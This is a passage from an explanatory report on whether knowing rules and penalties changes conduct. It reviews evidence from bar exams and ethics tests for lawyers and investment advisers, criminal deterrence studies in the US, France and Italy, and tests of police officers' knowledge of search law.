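Rozema had no individual records for graduates who were never sanctioned, so he used the number of applicants and the pass rates to estimate how many graduates of the four schools became lawyers after the change. An error in that estimate would change the sanction rate. For example, 39 sanctioned lawyers would be 3.9% of 1,000 licensed lawyers but 4.3% of 900. His checks suggested that such errors made little difference. He also warns that the comparison group included lawyers in large cities, where the legal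 market differs from that of the four schools' graduates, and that four small states in the 1980s may not resemble the rest of the country.

### Lawyers in Wisconsin with and without the exam

Markovic tested whether the bar exam reduces misconduct by studying Wisconsin, the only state where most lawyers never had to take it. Graduates of Wisconsin's two law schools, who make up 62.9% of its active lawyers, are exempt from the exam, while graduates of other schools must take it. Wisconsin does not require the MPRE of either group, so comparing them removes the main confounder in Rozema's study.

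From 2005 to 2019, Wisconsin published 542 disciplinary decisions about lawyers who practise in the state. Lawyers with the diploma privilege made up 62.9% of the profession and accounted for 347 of the decisions, or 64.0%. There were 43 decisions for every 1,000 lawyers with the privilege and 41 for every 1,000 who took the exam. Adding 124 decisions about lawyers now based elsewhere lowers the privilege group's share of decisions to 62.0%. Neither share of decisions differs significantly from the group's share of the profession.

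This sample is large enough to be fairly informative. If lawyers admitted without an exam had about 1.3 times the sanction rate of other lawyers (5.1/3.9), as Rozema estimated, they would account for about 69% of the decisions. Their observed share was 64.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 68%. The true interval is somewhat wider because 17% of the cases involved repeat offenders, and decisions about the same lawyer are not independent. Even so, the Wisconsin figures are more consistent with a very small effect, or none, than with one as large as Rozema's.

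The comparison is fair only if the two groups are otherwise alike. Everyone in the privilege group went to one of two law schools and most of the exam group went elsewhere, so the effect of the exam can't be separated from the effect of the school. Markovic compared 50 randomly chosen lawyers from each group and found no notable differences in sex, experience or type of practice. But these samples are small, and nine of the privilege lawyers (18%) worked in large firms, compared with five of the exam lawyers (10%). Wisconsin's exam also has a low passing score, so many people who pass it might fail a harder exam.

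Lawyers with the privilege also know the law, since they must earn at least 84 credits at law school, 60 of them in listed legal subjects. Both groups studied law for years, but only one then sat a further exam, so Markovic's figures can help show whether the exam affects conduct, but not whether legal knowledge does.

### Comparing states

Markovic also compared Wisconsin with other states, using the complaints and charges that disciplinary authorities reported to the American Bar Association from 2015 to 2017. Some of the figures are below.

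| State | Admission policy | Complaints per 100 lawyers a year | Charges per 100 lawyers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Diploma privilege | 7.4 | 0.16 |
| Delaware | Even experienced lawyers from other states must pass its exam | 4.2 | 0.39 |
| Louisiana | Same as Delaware | 13.0 | 0.58 |
| Colorado | High cut score | 13.3 | 0.19 |
| Minnesota | Low cut score | 4.4 | 0.13 |
| Average of the states surveyed | | 7.3 | 0.31 |

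Wisconsin's complaint rate is average, and only five of the 38 jurisdictions with usable data had a lower charge rate. But this comparison could easily miss a real effect. If Rozema's estimate is right and applies to complaints as well as sanctions, having every Wisconsin lawyer take the exam would lower the state's complaint rate from 7.4 to about 6.2. That change is too small to detect by comparing Wisconsin with states whose rates run from 4.2 to 17.8. The ranking of states also depends on the measure, since Colorado has three times Delaware's complaint rate but half its charge rate.

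In *Examining the California Cut Score*, Winick, Quintanilla and colleagues (2020) compared bar exam cut scores with attorney discipline in up to 48 jurisdictions from 2013 to 2018. They found no relationship between a state's cut score and its complaints, formal charges or disciplinary actions. A commentary in JURIST reached the same result for bar exam pass rates, using data from at least 40 states in each year.

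Winick and colleagues conclude that, as far as disciplinary statistics can measure, a high cut score does not protect the public better. Their data make a large effect unlikely but can't rule out a moderate one, because discipline tends to come long after the exam. JURIST reports that in Illinois, lawyers in their first five years of practice made up 12.5% of the profession but only 4.1% of those under investigation. Most of the lawyers disciplined between 2013 and 2018 had therefore passed the exam many years earlier, sometimes under a different cut score.

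States also enforce their rules differently. Florida and Illinois do not issue private reprimands, while other states do, and a few states send lawyers with addictions to treatment instead of punishing them. Cut scores vary little, so range restriction is a problem here too. Most states that use the Uniform Bar Exam set theirs at 266 or 270 out of 400.

The downside of a high cut score is easier to measure. At California's old cut score of 1440, 805 of every 1,000 white candidates eventually passed, compared with 531 of every 1,000 Black candidates. California's Supreme Court lowered the score to 1390 in 2020. This will eventually allow a before-and-after study like Rozema's, but if the new lawyers are like their predecessors, few will face discipline until the 2030s.

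### Tests and courses on the rules of conduct

An exam on the rules that lawyers break might prevent more misconduct than the bar exam does. The MPRE has 60 multiple-choice questions on topics such as confidentiality, conflicts of interest and the safekeeping of clients' money, according to NCBE's *The Multistate Professional Responsibility Examination (MPRE)*. Chase College of Law tells students in *About the Multistate Professional Responsibility Examination* that the exam tests knowledge of the rules, not a candidate's personal values.

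In a separate, unpublished manuscript from 2020, Rozema estimated that adopting the MPRE lowered misconduct by 20%. Markovic, who reports the figure, says it may be too high. If it is right, the MPRE could account for most of the gap in the four states that abolished the diploma privilege. A 20% reduction would lower the 5.1% rate to about 4.1%, leaving only 0.2 of the 1.2 percentage points for the bar exam and everything else. That would also fit Wisconsin, where neither group had to take the MPRE and their discipline rates were nearly equal. This calculation is rough because the two estimates come from different groups of lawyers.

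JURIST found no link between a state's MPRE cut score and its rate of complaints or sanctions. This is compatible with Rozema's 20% figure, because adopting the test gives every candidate a reason to study the rules, while raising the cut score mainly affects those who would otherwise have passed narrowly. Cut scores run from 75 to 86, and a candidate would read much the same material to reach either.

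Most states also require lawyers to attend courses throughout their careers. According to Schein's *Mandatory Continuing Legal Education* (2020), these courses were justified as a way to make lawyers more competent and improve ethical compliance. In a 2019 study that Markovic cites in support of ethics training, Frank Fagan examined the ethics part of the requirement in the fifty states and Washington, DC from 2007 to 2014. He compared each jurisdiction with itself as its requirement changed, and found that each additional required hour of ethics training per year was associated with about 10.5% fewer misconduct charges.

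That effect is surprisingly large for one hour of instruction, and the estimate rests on only 25 changes in 14 jurisdictions. Results varied by jurisdiction. After Nebraska began requiring two hours of instruction a year, its charges fell from an average of 34 a year to 20. New Jersey also introduced a two-hour requirement, but its charges rose from 213 to 249, and in Montana charges halved after the state dropped its requirement.

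Fagan's regressions control for the number of lawyers in each state, but he acknowledges that the result depends on strong assumptions. One reason to doubt it is that states choose when to change their rules. A state bar may add an hour of ethics after an unusually bad year, when charges would probably have fallen the following year anyway. A cut in the budget for prosecuting lawyers for misconduct would also reduce charges, even if lawyers behaved no better.

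### A securities exam with fewer questions on ethics

The strongest evidence that studying conduct rules affects behaviour comes from finance. In *Can ethics be taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) studied the Series 66, a US exam for investment advisers whose content changed in 2010. The share of marks for questions on rules and ethics fell from 80% to 50%, and technical material made up the difference, according to Roddel's (2019) University of Notre Dame summary of the research, also titled *Can ethics be taught?* The rules section includes how advisers may charge clients and what they must disclose to them. The technical topics in NASAA's *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011) include financial ratios and rates of return.

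Kowaleski and colleagues used records of nearly 1.2 million advisers and other representatives at US brokerage firms between 2007 and 2017. They compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. Those who had passed the older version, which had more ethics content, were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct.

This design avoids two problems in the research on lawyers. Everyone in the comparison passed an exam for the same qualification, so it compares two syllabuses, whereas Rozema compared an exam with no exam. It also compares advisers in the same workplace, which the studies of bar exam results could not do for lawyers. Two advisers in the same Boston office in 2014, for example, have the same managers and similar clients.

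People who passed the new exam might still have differed from those who passed the old one. Bart Mallon, a lawyer who writes the Hedge Fund Law Blog, noted that the pass mark was to rise to 75% on the day the new content took effect. A higher pass mark should select abler candidates. If abler candidates behave better, the advisers who took the new exam should have had cleaner records than their colleagues, but their records were worse. The higher pass mark therefore probably doesn't explain the difference, and it may have hidden part of the new content's effect.

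It is harder to rule out that the extra technical questions favoured people who were good at finance and less interested in the rules. Kowaleski and colleagues say that selection does not seem to be the whole explanation, but it may still be part of it. Everyone who took the older exam also qualified earlier, which complicates the comparison. Roddel reports that the researchers compared people with similar experience. But in any given year, an adviser who qualified in 2009 has a year more experience than one who qualified in 2010, and also entered the industry during a financial crisis.

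### Learning the rules or learning what the profession expects

Candidates who face more questions on the rules presumably learn more of them. But the gap in misconduct included fraud and theft, which advisers know are illegal without taking an exam, so better rule knowledge can't explain that part of the gap. Kowaleski and colleagues think the exam changed advisers' views of what conduct was acceptable. Sutherland suggests on MIT Sloan's website that ethics training makes advisers value their reputations more and makes misconduct psychologically harder for them. On this view, an exam with four-fifths of its marks for rules and ethics signals to newcomers that the profession takes both seriously.

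The exam's content made the most difference to people with clean records, and little or none to those who had already committed misconduct or had spent several years in the industry. This is consistent with people taking the exam as a signal of what conduct is tolerated, since those who have worked somewhere for years already know what their colleagues tolerate. But they have also had years to pick up the rules, so the pattern is consistent with ordinary learning too.

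Advisers' responses to other people's misconduct are more revealing. Those who had passed the older exam were more likely to leave firms with scandals, including Wells Fargo during its account fraud scandal, and their departures also predicted future scandals. Someone who had learned only to follow the rules in their own work would have less reason to resign. These advisers may have been less willing to work with people who broke the rules, and they may also have recognized sooner that something was wrong.

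According to JURIST, most candidates cram for the MPRE for a few days, and memorising ethics rules is unlikely to make lawyers behave ethically. If the test works by teaching rules, forgetting them quickly should remove most of its value, but if it works as a signal, lawyers could forget nearly every answer and still behave better for having had to take it.

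## Public knowledge of criminal penalties and offending

Lawyers and investment advisers have to study the rules that bind them, but the general public does not have to study criminal law. Governments nevertheless lengthen prison sentences in the hope that potential offenders will notice and be deterred. Paternoster's *How much do we really know about criminal deterrence?* defines deterrence as not committing a crime for fear of punishment. Knowledge of the rules matters little here, because burglars already know that burglary is illegal. Deterrence depends instead on knowledge of penalties and the perceived risk of punishment.

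### How a longer sentence is supposed to prevent a crime

If a legislature raises the usual sentence for burglary from two years to four, the change will deter a burglary only if the courts impose the longer sentence and a potential burglar comes to believe that they do. He must then weigh the longer sentence against what he expects to gain from the burglary, and decide against it.

Any of these steps can fail. Judges may keep giving two-year sentences. The burglar may never hear of the change, or he may assume that the police will never catch him. He may be too drunk to weigh the penalty. Or he may steal from parked cars instead, so that total crime doesn't fall.

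Researchers usually study the later steps by asking people how likely they think punishment is and how often they break the law. With few exceptions, people who perceive higher risks report committing less crime, according to *Criminal Deterrence Research*. But the link is weak. In a 1993 study of drug laws cited by Tyler (2024) in *Perceptual Deterrence*, differences in perceived risk accounted for about 5% of the variation in drug use, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22. Tyler concludes from a review of the research that the perceived certainty of punishment matters most, followed by its speed and then its severity.

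Even if perceived risk influences crime, a government can use this to reduce offending only if its policies change how people perceive that risk. In *Arrested Development*, Pickett and Roche (2016) write that deterrence crucially assumes both that people weigh costs and benefits before offending and that policy changes their perceptions of risk. They argue that the evidence does not support the second assumption.

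### What people know about criminal law

People are often wrong about employment law and their own rights, but they might know criminal law better because crime is in the news every day. Darley, Robinson and Carlsmith (2001) tested this in *The Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law*, using rules that differ between US states. If people know their own state's law, their answers should differ between those states too.

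The survey covered 203 employees of state universities in Texas, Wisconsin, North Dakota and South Dakota. They had lived in their states for 28 years on average, and nearly half had a master's degree or a doctorate. Each read four short stories and chose a punishment on a scale from no liability to the death penalty, first based on their own opinion and then on what they thought their state's law was. The table gives the percentage who thought their state would punish the person in the story.

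| Conduct in the story | States with the unusual law | Expected punishment in those states | Expected punishment in the other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking past an unconscious mugging victim without phoning for help | Wisconsin (a crime) | 36% | 39% |
| Not reporting the whereabouts of a friend who committed a felony | South Dakota (a crime) | 80% | 76% |
| Killing an attacker when it was possible to drive away safely | North Dakota and Wisconsin (a crime) | 79% | 71% |
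| Killing a retreating burglar to recover stolen property | Texas (lawful) | 49% | 77% |

If everyone knew the law, the two percentages in each row would be 100 points apart. The actual gaps were −3, 4, 8 and 28 points, with positive numbers indicating the expected direction, and only the Texas gap was statistically significant. Longer-term residents did not give more accurate answers, and education made little difference overall. On the duty to retreat, better-educated residents of North Dakota and Wisconsin gave less accurate answers (r = −0.30).

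Most respondents seem to have guessed that the law matched their own opinion. In all four stories, the punishment people favoured predicted the punishment they thought their state would impose. Darley and colleagues suspect that this explains the Texas gap too. They think Texans were already more lenient towards people who kill to defend property, and that legislators who shared this attitude wrote it into law. The gap disappeared when the researchers controlled for attitudes.

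These results apply to unusual rules, which Darley and colleagues chose because people could not work them out from common moral views, as they can with the law against murder. Only 29% of the people the researchers contacted took part, and with about 50 people from each state, the study could have missed a small difference. Still, the penalty for ignoring an injured stranger cannot deter a Wisconsin resident who doesn't know that doing so is a crime.

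Cannabis is a fairer test because many people use it and so have a practical reason to learn the penalty. States differ widely in how they punish possession, yet studies have found only patchy evidence that removing criminal penalties changes use. In *Do Citizens Know Whether Their State Has Decriminalized Marijuana?* (2009), MacCoun, Pacula and colleagues used national survey data to see whether people knew their state's penalties. They argue that use responds weakly to these changes partly because users do not realise the penalties have changed.

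Anderson (2002), in *The Deterrence Hypothesis and Picking Pockets at the Pickpocket's Hanging*, reports that 76% of active criminals, and 89% of the most violent ones, either saw no risk of capture or did not know the likely punishment. Because these figures combine two groups, they do not show how many offenders were ignorant of the penalties. A robber who knew the penalty but was sure of getting away would count towards the 76%. So would the thieves in the article's title, who stole from the crowd at another pickpocket's execution and almost certainly knew the penalty.

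### Whether beliefs follow actual punishment

People who are wrong about exact penalties could still know roughly whether their area is harsh or lenient. If so, residents of counties that punish robbery more severely would expect more severe punishment, and deterrence could still work. *The Missing Link in General Deterrence Research* (Kleck, Sever et al., 2005) tested this with telephone interviews of 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties in the United States. It compared their answers about the certainty, severity and speed of punishment for homicide, robbery, aggravated assault and burglary with each county's actual record.

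Five measures of punishment for each of four crimes gave 20 estimates of how actual punishment affects beliefs about punishment. Two were positive and statistically significant, one was negative and significant, and 17 were not significant. At the 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one significant result in 20 on average, and three or more about 8% of the time if the estimates were independent. The two positive results are therefore weak evidence of a real link.

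Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Gary Kleck* reports no significant difference in how well informed the criminals and non-criminals in the sample were. Individual errors might still cancel out, so that a county's average guess is accurate even if half its residents guess too high and half guess too low. *Deterrence and Macro-Level Perceptions of Punishment Risks* (Kleck and Barnes, 2013) examined this possibility, and Pickett and Roche list it among several studies that found no relation between actual and perceived risk.

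Having more police officers doesn't seem to make people think arrest is more likely either. In another study of 1,500 adults in 54 urban counties, residents of counties with a strong police presence thought arrest slightly less likely, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. This finding is compatible with the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence*, which recommends visible policing because the sight of an officer affects offenders more than a new law with harsher penalties. A thief who sees a patrol car outside a shop learns something about the risk at that shop, even if he has no idea how many officers the county employs.

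Criminologists disagree about how much these null results matter. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* describes one group that treats them as a challenge to deterrence theory and another that considers them misleading. Pickett and Roche belong to the first group and think prominent reviews have dismissed the findings too quickly.

The main weakness of the county survey is that most respondents will never consider committing a robbery. A retired teacher has no reason to learn the average robbery sentence in her county, and her ignorance doesn't affect the number of robberies there. Apel (2013), in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, found that beliefs are more accurate in studies that ask offenders and young people about common offences such as drug use. Apel's later review of the same title concludes that people know the legal penalties imperfectly but do notice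 changes in enforcement, especially for conduct that concerns them personally. Active offenders may therefore be better informed than the public, although the similar answers from criminals and non-criminals in the county survey are evidence against this.

### Why beliefs can matter when penalties do not

If penalties affect crime only through beliefs, their effect is the product of two links. Let a be the effect of actual punishment on beliefs, and b the effect of beliefs on offending, with everything measured in standard deviations. Then:

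effect of actual punishment on offending = a × b

The correlation of 0.22 from the drug study gives b = −0.22, if we treat that correlation as causal. If a were 0.10, the total effect would be −0.022, and differences in punishment would account for about 0.05% of the variation in offending. If a is zero, the total effect is zero, however strongly beliefs influence conduct. The estimates from the 54 counties suggest that a is close to zero, and therefore that changing the penalties would do little to deter crime.

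These estimates don't measure b. A teenager who gets her ideas about the police from television may believe that shops catch nearly every thief, and that false belief may keep her from stealing. A belief that everyone shares may also prevent crime. If residents of all 54 counties expect armed robbers to go to prison, this expectation could prevent thousands of robberies without producing any correlation, because it doesn't vary between counties. The null results are therefore evidence against small changes in penalties deterring crime, but having criminal penalties at all may still prevent a great deal of it.

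Public knowledge of penalties also affects how researchers should interpret crime statistics. *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks* (Kleck, 2016) says that more than 80% of the deterrence research in economics journals compares whole areas and uses actual punishment as a stand-in for perceived punishment. If actual and perceived punishment are unrelated, a drop in crime after longer sentences must have a cause other than deterrence. One possibility is that longer sentences keep offenders in prison, where they can't commit burglaries.

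### A French law that offenders learned about in court

In August 2007, France introduced minimum sentences for people convicted of an offence similar to one on their record from the previous five years. The minimums applied to a thief who stole again, for example, but not to someone convicted of drug use who later stole. The minimum was one year for offences with a maximum of three years, and four years for offences with a maximum of ten. Judges could go lower only if they gave special reasons.

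The courts did apply the law. Ouss and Philippe (2024) found in *Are mandatory minimum sentences an effective tool to prevent recidivism?* that the average total sentence for these offenders, including prison, probation and suspended time, rose from 230 to 430 days. Sentences did not change for first-time offenders or for people with a different kind of offence on their record, so those two groups serve as a comparison.

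Offences covered by the law did not fall in the months after it took effect, either in absolute terms or relative to other offences. News coverage was heavy, but only 5% of the relevant articles in two major newspapers and 15% of television reports explained which offenders the law covered. In 2006, 39% of convicted people already had a conviction, but only 7.5% fitted the legal definition. In *Research Q&A*, Philippe told Kilfoyle that the government had aimed its campaign at voters rather than criminals.

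People who received the harsher sentences did change their behaviour. In the four years after release, they committed an average of 1.17 offences of the kind the law covered, compared with 1.35 for similar offenders sentenced under the old rules. The reduction was 11% after adjustment for age, type of offence and other factors. They committed about as many other offences as before. If they had changed only because longer imprisonment left them older or more cautious, both kinds of offence should have fallen.

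An earlier version of the research, Philippe's *Learning by doing*, includes another comparison that points more directly to knowledge. French judges must refer to the law when they explain a sentence. Offenders who attended their trial later avoided the offences it covered, but those who missed it did not, even though they received harsher sentences. This isn't conclusive, because people who skip their trials may be harder to deter for other reasons. The published version, *Learning by offending* (2024), says more cautiously that the pattern is consistent with a better understanding of the law.

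This knowledge hardly spread. Co-defendants sentenced alongside these offenders also committed fewer of the relevant offences afterwards, but there was no such drop among people who had offended with them in the past or defendants who were in the same courtroom that day for a different case.

The French results suggest that ignorance was one reason the law failed to deter people at first, but that better knowledge would have helped only modestly, since offending fell by only 11% among people who had personally experienced a near doubling of sentences. Learning through personal experience of sentencing is also expensive. Ouss and Philippe cite an estimate of 4,000 additional prisoners, which at €100 a day each comes to €146 million a year.

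### Offending as a source of knowledge

Offenders may learn about penalties by being punished. A French burglar, for example, may learn the minimum sentence from the judge who imposes it. A survey could therefore find that the people who know the most about penalties have committed the most crime, even if that knowledge has since reduced their offending.

Frequent offenders may see little risk of being caught because they have got away with past crimes, so a survey that links low perceived risk to offending doesn't show which caused the other. Imagine a shoplifter who starts out believing that shops catch three thieves in ten, and who gives this belief as much weight as ten thefts she had witnessed herself. If she then steals ten times without getting caught, her estimate falls to 3 in 20, or 15%. A survey taken at that point would record a frequent thief who sees little risk, but her estimate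 is low because her thefts succeeded. If a guard catches her the next time, her estimate rises to 4 in 21, or 19%.

Apel's 2013 review reports that people who offend without being caught lower their estimates of the risk of being caught. Philippe cites three studies that followed the same people over time and measured how their perceived risk changed with their own offending and arrests. Such learning is compatible with the null results from the 54 counties, because one person's few thefts and arrests are a tiny sample for judging the local arrest rate.

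Experience can also affect conduct directly. A 2020 study by Libor Dušek and Christian Traxler, which Philippe cites, found that Czech drivers tend to slow down after receiving a speeding ticket. But more accurate beliefs about penalties don't always improve conduct. Young people in the United States realise that penalties become more severe at the age of majority, though they underestimate the change. Randi Hjalmarsson found in 2009 that this realisation had no effect on the crimes they reported committing.

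Measuring beliefs first and conduct later can reduce the problem of reverse causation. Grasmick and Bryjak interviewed people once and found that those who expected severe and likely punishment reported less past crime. In *The Deterrent Effect of Perceived Severity*, Paternoster and Iovanni objected that the crimes came before the beliefs, and reexamined the question with data collected from the same people at different times. This method still leaves room for confounders such as a cautious temperament. It is better to compare people who face different penalties for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

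### Italian prisoners released under threat

Italy unintentionally created such a situation on 1 August 2006, when it released almost 22,000 prisoners, more than a third of its prison population, to relieve overcrowding. The pardon removed up to three years from each sentence, but anyone who committed another crime within five years and received more than two years for it would also have to serve the time that the pardon had cancelled.

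Suppose two men are serving three-year sentences for theft when the pardon releases them on the same day. One entered prison 30 months earlier and has six months left, while the other entered 12 months earlier and has 24 months left. If each commits a robbery that autumn and receives the same sentence for it, the second man will spend 18 months longer in prison than the first, only because he started his original sentence later.

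Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, used these differences to study 20,950 former prisoners. They argue that among people with the same original sentence, the date of entry into prison was effectively random. People with more and less time remaining were similar in age, education, employment and type of crime, although the group with more time remaining included slightly more Italians.

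Within seven months, 11.5% of the former prisoners were back in prison on a new charge. The rate was 12.9% for those with less time remaining than typical for their sentence (8.5 months on average) and 10.2% for those with more (19.7 months). In the main regression, each additional month remaining lowered the probability of a return to prison by 0.16 percentage points. An extra year would therefore reduce an 11.5% risk to about 9.6%.

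Drago and colleagues convert this into an elasticity, which is the percentage change in reoffending for a 1% increase in the expected sentence. They take the expected sentence for a new crime to be the average original sentence plus the average time remaining:

elasticity = −(0.0016 / 0.115) × (39.0 + 14.5) ≈ −0.74

If this is right, a sentence 50% longer would reduce reoffending by more than a third over seven months. That is a much stronger response than in the French research.

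The estimate assumes that the time people had already spent in prison did not affect their later conduct. But each additional month remaining on a sentence is also a month the person did not serve. If serving time makes people more likely to reoffend, the estimate overstates deterrence, because part of the apparent effect comes from the shorter stay. If serving time reduces reoffending, as one study of prisoners in the US state of Georgia found, the estimate understates deterrence.

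The researchers used prison records, which do not include what each person believed about the threat. But former prisoners could easily have worked it out by subtracting the time they had served from their original sentence. The results are some evidence that they did, because the threat could not have deterred people who did not know about it. Among people with original sentences of more than 69 months, however, the time remaining made almost no detectable difference.

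The Italian threat was also much easier to understand than the French law. A former prisoner in Milan knew that a serious new offence, whether a burglary or a drug offence, would add, say, 20 months to his sentence. A French offender had to know which earlier convictions counted as similar, and most news reports did not include this. The Italians had also just left prison, so they knew what 20 months there would be like. For the same reason, Drago and colleagues doubt that their results necessarily apply to people who have never been in prison.

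### Telling selected offenders what will happen

Focused deterrence is meant to create this kind of personal threat. The police identify the people most likely to be involved in serious crime, tell them what will happen if they continue, and concentrate enforcement on them. Few people need to hear the message. Tyler reports that even in high-crime areas, only about 6% of people are involved in violence.

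Concentrating enforcement matters because very small risks of punishment may have no influence. Tyler cites Raymond Paternoster's estimate that a risk below about 30% has little or no effect on behaviour. The average risk is often lower than that. Drago and colleagues cite figures showing that police in Italy did not find the offender for about 78% of crimes reported in 2006. Suppose a city's detectives solve 60 of 600 robberies a year, or 10%. If one gang commits 100 of those robberies and the detectives put most of their effort into that gang, they might solve 40 of its robberies. The gang's risk would then be 40%, above the 30% threshold, with no increase in the police budget.

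The approach also conveys more than a sentencing statute, which covers only the size of the punishment. The article *Deterrence* describes deterrence as communication that must persuade a potential offender that the authorities will probably detect the crime, that they will then probably catch and punish him, and that the punishment will outweigh the gain. A gang member whom the police have warned by name has good reason to believe that they would probably detect his crime and that he would then probably be caught and punished.

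However, focused deterrence changes both the real risk and people's knowledge of it, so it is hard to tell how much of any reduction in crime comes from the warning. Project Safe Neighborhoods, a US programme that Philippe mentions, combined longer sentences with workshops and publicity. Researchers could better isolate the warning's effect by identifying a group of offenders, warning a randomly chosen half, and having the law enforced equally against all of them. Tax authorities have run roughly similar experiments with enforcement letters to taxpayers.

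Warnings also lose their effect without enforcement. Tyler describes a 1982 study by H. Laurence Ross of publicity for crackdowns on drunk driving. Offences fell when people heard about the crackdowns, which suggests that changing perceived risk can change conduct. But drivers gradually realised that the police still caught few of them, and drunk driving returned to its previous level.

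## Police knowledge of search law and lawful searches

Police officers study search law at the academy, use it on patrol and can lose a case by getting it wrong. If legal knowledge leads to lawful conduct, the link should be easy to find among them. But in the United States, officers have done poorly on tests of search law, and researchers who watched officers at work judged nearly a third of their searches unconstitutional. It is less clear how many of those searches happened because officers did not know the law.

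### The limits on police searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. To search a home, police generally need a warrant, which is written permission from a judge. Elsewhere they can often search without one, but they need a good enough reason. Officers may briefly stop and question someone if they can point to specific facts suggesting that the person is involved in a crime. To pat the person down for weapons, they must also reasonably believe that the person is armed and dangerous. Searching a car's trunk for drugs requires probable cause, a higher standard that means roughly a fair probability that the drugs are there.

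Courts enforce these limits mainly through the exclusionary rule. The rule makes evidence inadmissible if officers obtained it by forbidden means (Oaks, 1970). The Supreme Court created it in 1914 and extended it to the states in 1961 (Conyers, 1983). If an officer finds a gun in an unlawful search, prosecutors usually cannot use it against the person searched. But the rule does not fine the officer, and it has no effect when an unlawful search finds nothing.

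Courts have also become more forgiving of officers' mistakes. According to *When the Exclusionary Rule Does Not Apply*, this began in earnest with *United States v. Leon*, in which police relied on a warrant that turned out to be invalid. In *Heien v. North Carolina* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police may lawfully stop someone based on a reasonable mistake about what the law forbids. Justice Kagan expected such mistakes to be "exceedingly rare". Logan's *The Harms of Heien* (2024) examined more than 270 later cases that relied on the decision and found that courts had judged the officer's mistake reasonable in 67% of them. An officer's ignorance of the law therefore often does no harm to the prosecution's case, although these cases don't show how often police get the law wrong.

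### Testing officers with a video

In 1971 Chief Justice Warren Burger doubted that police officers had the time or training to "read and grasp the nuances" of court rulings. In *Line Police Officer Knowledge of Search and Seizure Law*, Memory and Smith (1988) tested what officers knew. They made a video of six incidents, with 14 questions about what the officers shown could lawfully do, and played it to 478 uniformed patrol officers in 52 cities. They left out states whose own law was stricter than the Supreme Court's, so that each question had the same right answer in every city.

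In the last incident, two city officers arrive at a house where a sheriff's deputy has been shot. The man who apparently shot him lies wounded and handcuffed on the living room floor. Paramedics take both men to the hospital, where the deputy is pronounced dead, and the officers check that nobody else is in the house. The question is whether they may now search the whole house for evidence of the killing. The correct answer is that they need a warrant, as the Supreme Court had decided in 1978. The two wrong answers are that they may search because this is a homicide investigation, and that they may search because the suspect was arrested there. Only 47.9% of the officers tested chose the correct answer, compared with the third expected from guessing.

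Memory and Smith also gave the test to judges, prosecutors, trainees and students.

| Group | Number tested | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers | 478 | 59.4% |
| Criminal trial judges | 36 | 58.9% |
| Elected district attorneys | 15 | 61.4% |
| A district attorney and 11 assistants | 12 | 65.5% |
| Assistant district attorneys in a major city | 6 | 79.8% |
| Police trainees with no training in search law, at two academies | 24 and 17 | 40.8% and 47.5% |
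| Police trainees at a third academy, just after that training | 55 | 76% |
| University criminal justice students | 27 | 49.5% |
| Technical college students | 7 | 43.9% |

The officers scored only 10 to 19 points higher than people with no training in search law. Seventy-five of them got six or fewer questions right, which is about what the untrained groups averaged. These scores may overstate what police know, because the researchers could not always choose officers at random. In some cities the chief picked them, and in one they volunteered.

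The judges' low score is surprising, since all of them ruled on whether to exclude evidence and were attending a course on constitutional criminal procedure at the time. But it may not reflect the quality of their decisions, because the test required quick answers, while a judge deciding a real case can read the lawyers' arguments and look up the rulings. An officer at a roadside has to decide about as quickly as the test required, often under more stress. The other groups were also small, and none was a random sample.

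The high score of the 55 recently trained recruits suggests that recruits can learn a good deal of search law in training. The patrol officers had finished basic training an average of almost eight years earlier, so they may have forgotten much of it. But Memory and Smith found only a slight decline in scores over the first year on the job and no general relation between scores and time since training. The third academy may instead have taught the subject better than most.

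Officers scored somewhat higher if they had attended refresher courses more often or more recently, or had been involved in more cases where a court ruled on a search. Nearly half had never been closely involved in such a case. Education made little difference. Officers with a four-year degree scored about half a correct answer higher than those with only a high school diploma.

### Which mistakes lead to unlawful searches

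An officer can be wrong about the law without breaking it. For example, if he thinks he needs a warrant when he doesn't, he will search less than the law allows. The table shows seven of the 14 questions, including all four about things the police are not allowed to do.

| What the police want to do | Lawful? | Officers correct | Judges correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a suspect go to headquarters for fingerprinting without probable cause | No | 96.4% | 100% |
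| Enter someone else's home to arrest a suspect, without a search warrant | No | 76.8% | 44.4% |
| Search a house without a warrant because a homicide happened there | No | 47.9% | 72.2% |
| Search or frisk the customers of a business because they have a warrant to search it for drugs | No | 36.0% | 66.7% |
| Stop someone briefly for questioning on reasonable suspicion | Yes | 89.1% | 61.1% |
| Search containers in a car's trunk with probable cause but no warrant | Yes | 24.5% | 30.6% |
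| Search a movable car with probable cause but no warrant | Yes | 18.8% | 27.8% |

Across the test, officers overlooked a power that the police have in 27% of answers and claimed one that the police lack in 14%. About two-thirds of the mistakes would have led to too little searching, partly because ten of the 14 questions concerned powers that the police have. On the four questions about things the police may not do, officers averaged 64% correct. That score is more relevant to unlawful searches, although four questions are a small sample of search law.

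Officers who don't know their powers may also make other kinds of error. An officer who wrongly believes that he can't search a car without a warrant might ask the driver for consent, let the car go, or search it anyway. In the last case, the search would be lawful even though he believed he was breaking the law.

### Police chiefs and a change in the law

Officers can also break the law by following a rule that used to be correct. One question on the 1988 test asked whether police could search the passenger compartment of a car after arresting the driver, and 46% of officers correctly answered yes. In 2009 the Supreme Court restricted these searches in *Arizona v. Gant*. Police had arrested Rodney Gant for driving with a suspended licence, handcuffed him and locked him in a patrol car, and then found cocaine in his own car. The Court ruled the search unconstitutional. An arrest justifies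 searching a car only if the arrested person is unsecured and could reach into the passenger compartment, or if police could reasonably expect to find evidence of the offence that led to the arrest. Neither condition applied to Gant, whose car was unlikely to contain evidence of a suspended licence.

In *Police Vehicle Searches Incident to Arrest*, Totten and Cobkit (2017) surveyed the police chiefs of 250 large cities in 2015 to test whether they knew about the change. They received 42 usable replies. Although 88% of respondents had heard of *Gant*, only 62% knew that the old rule no longer applied. Just 45% correctly identified the exception for an arrested person within reach of the car, and 51% the exception for evidence.

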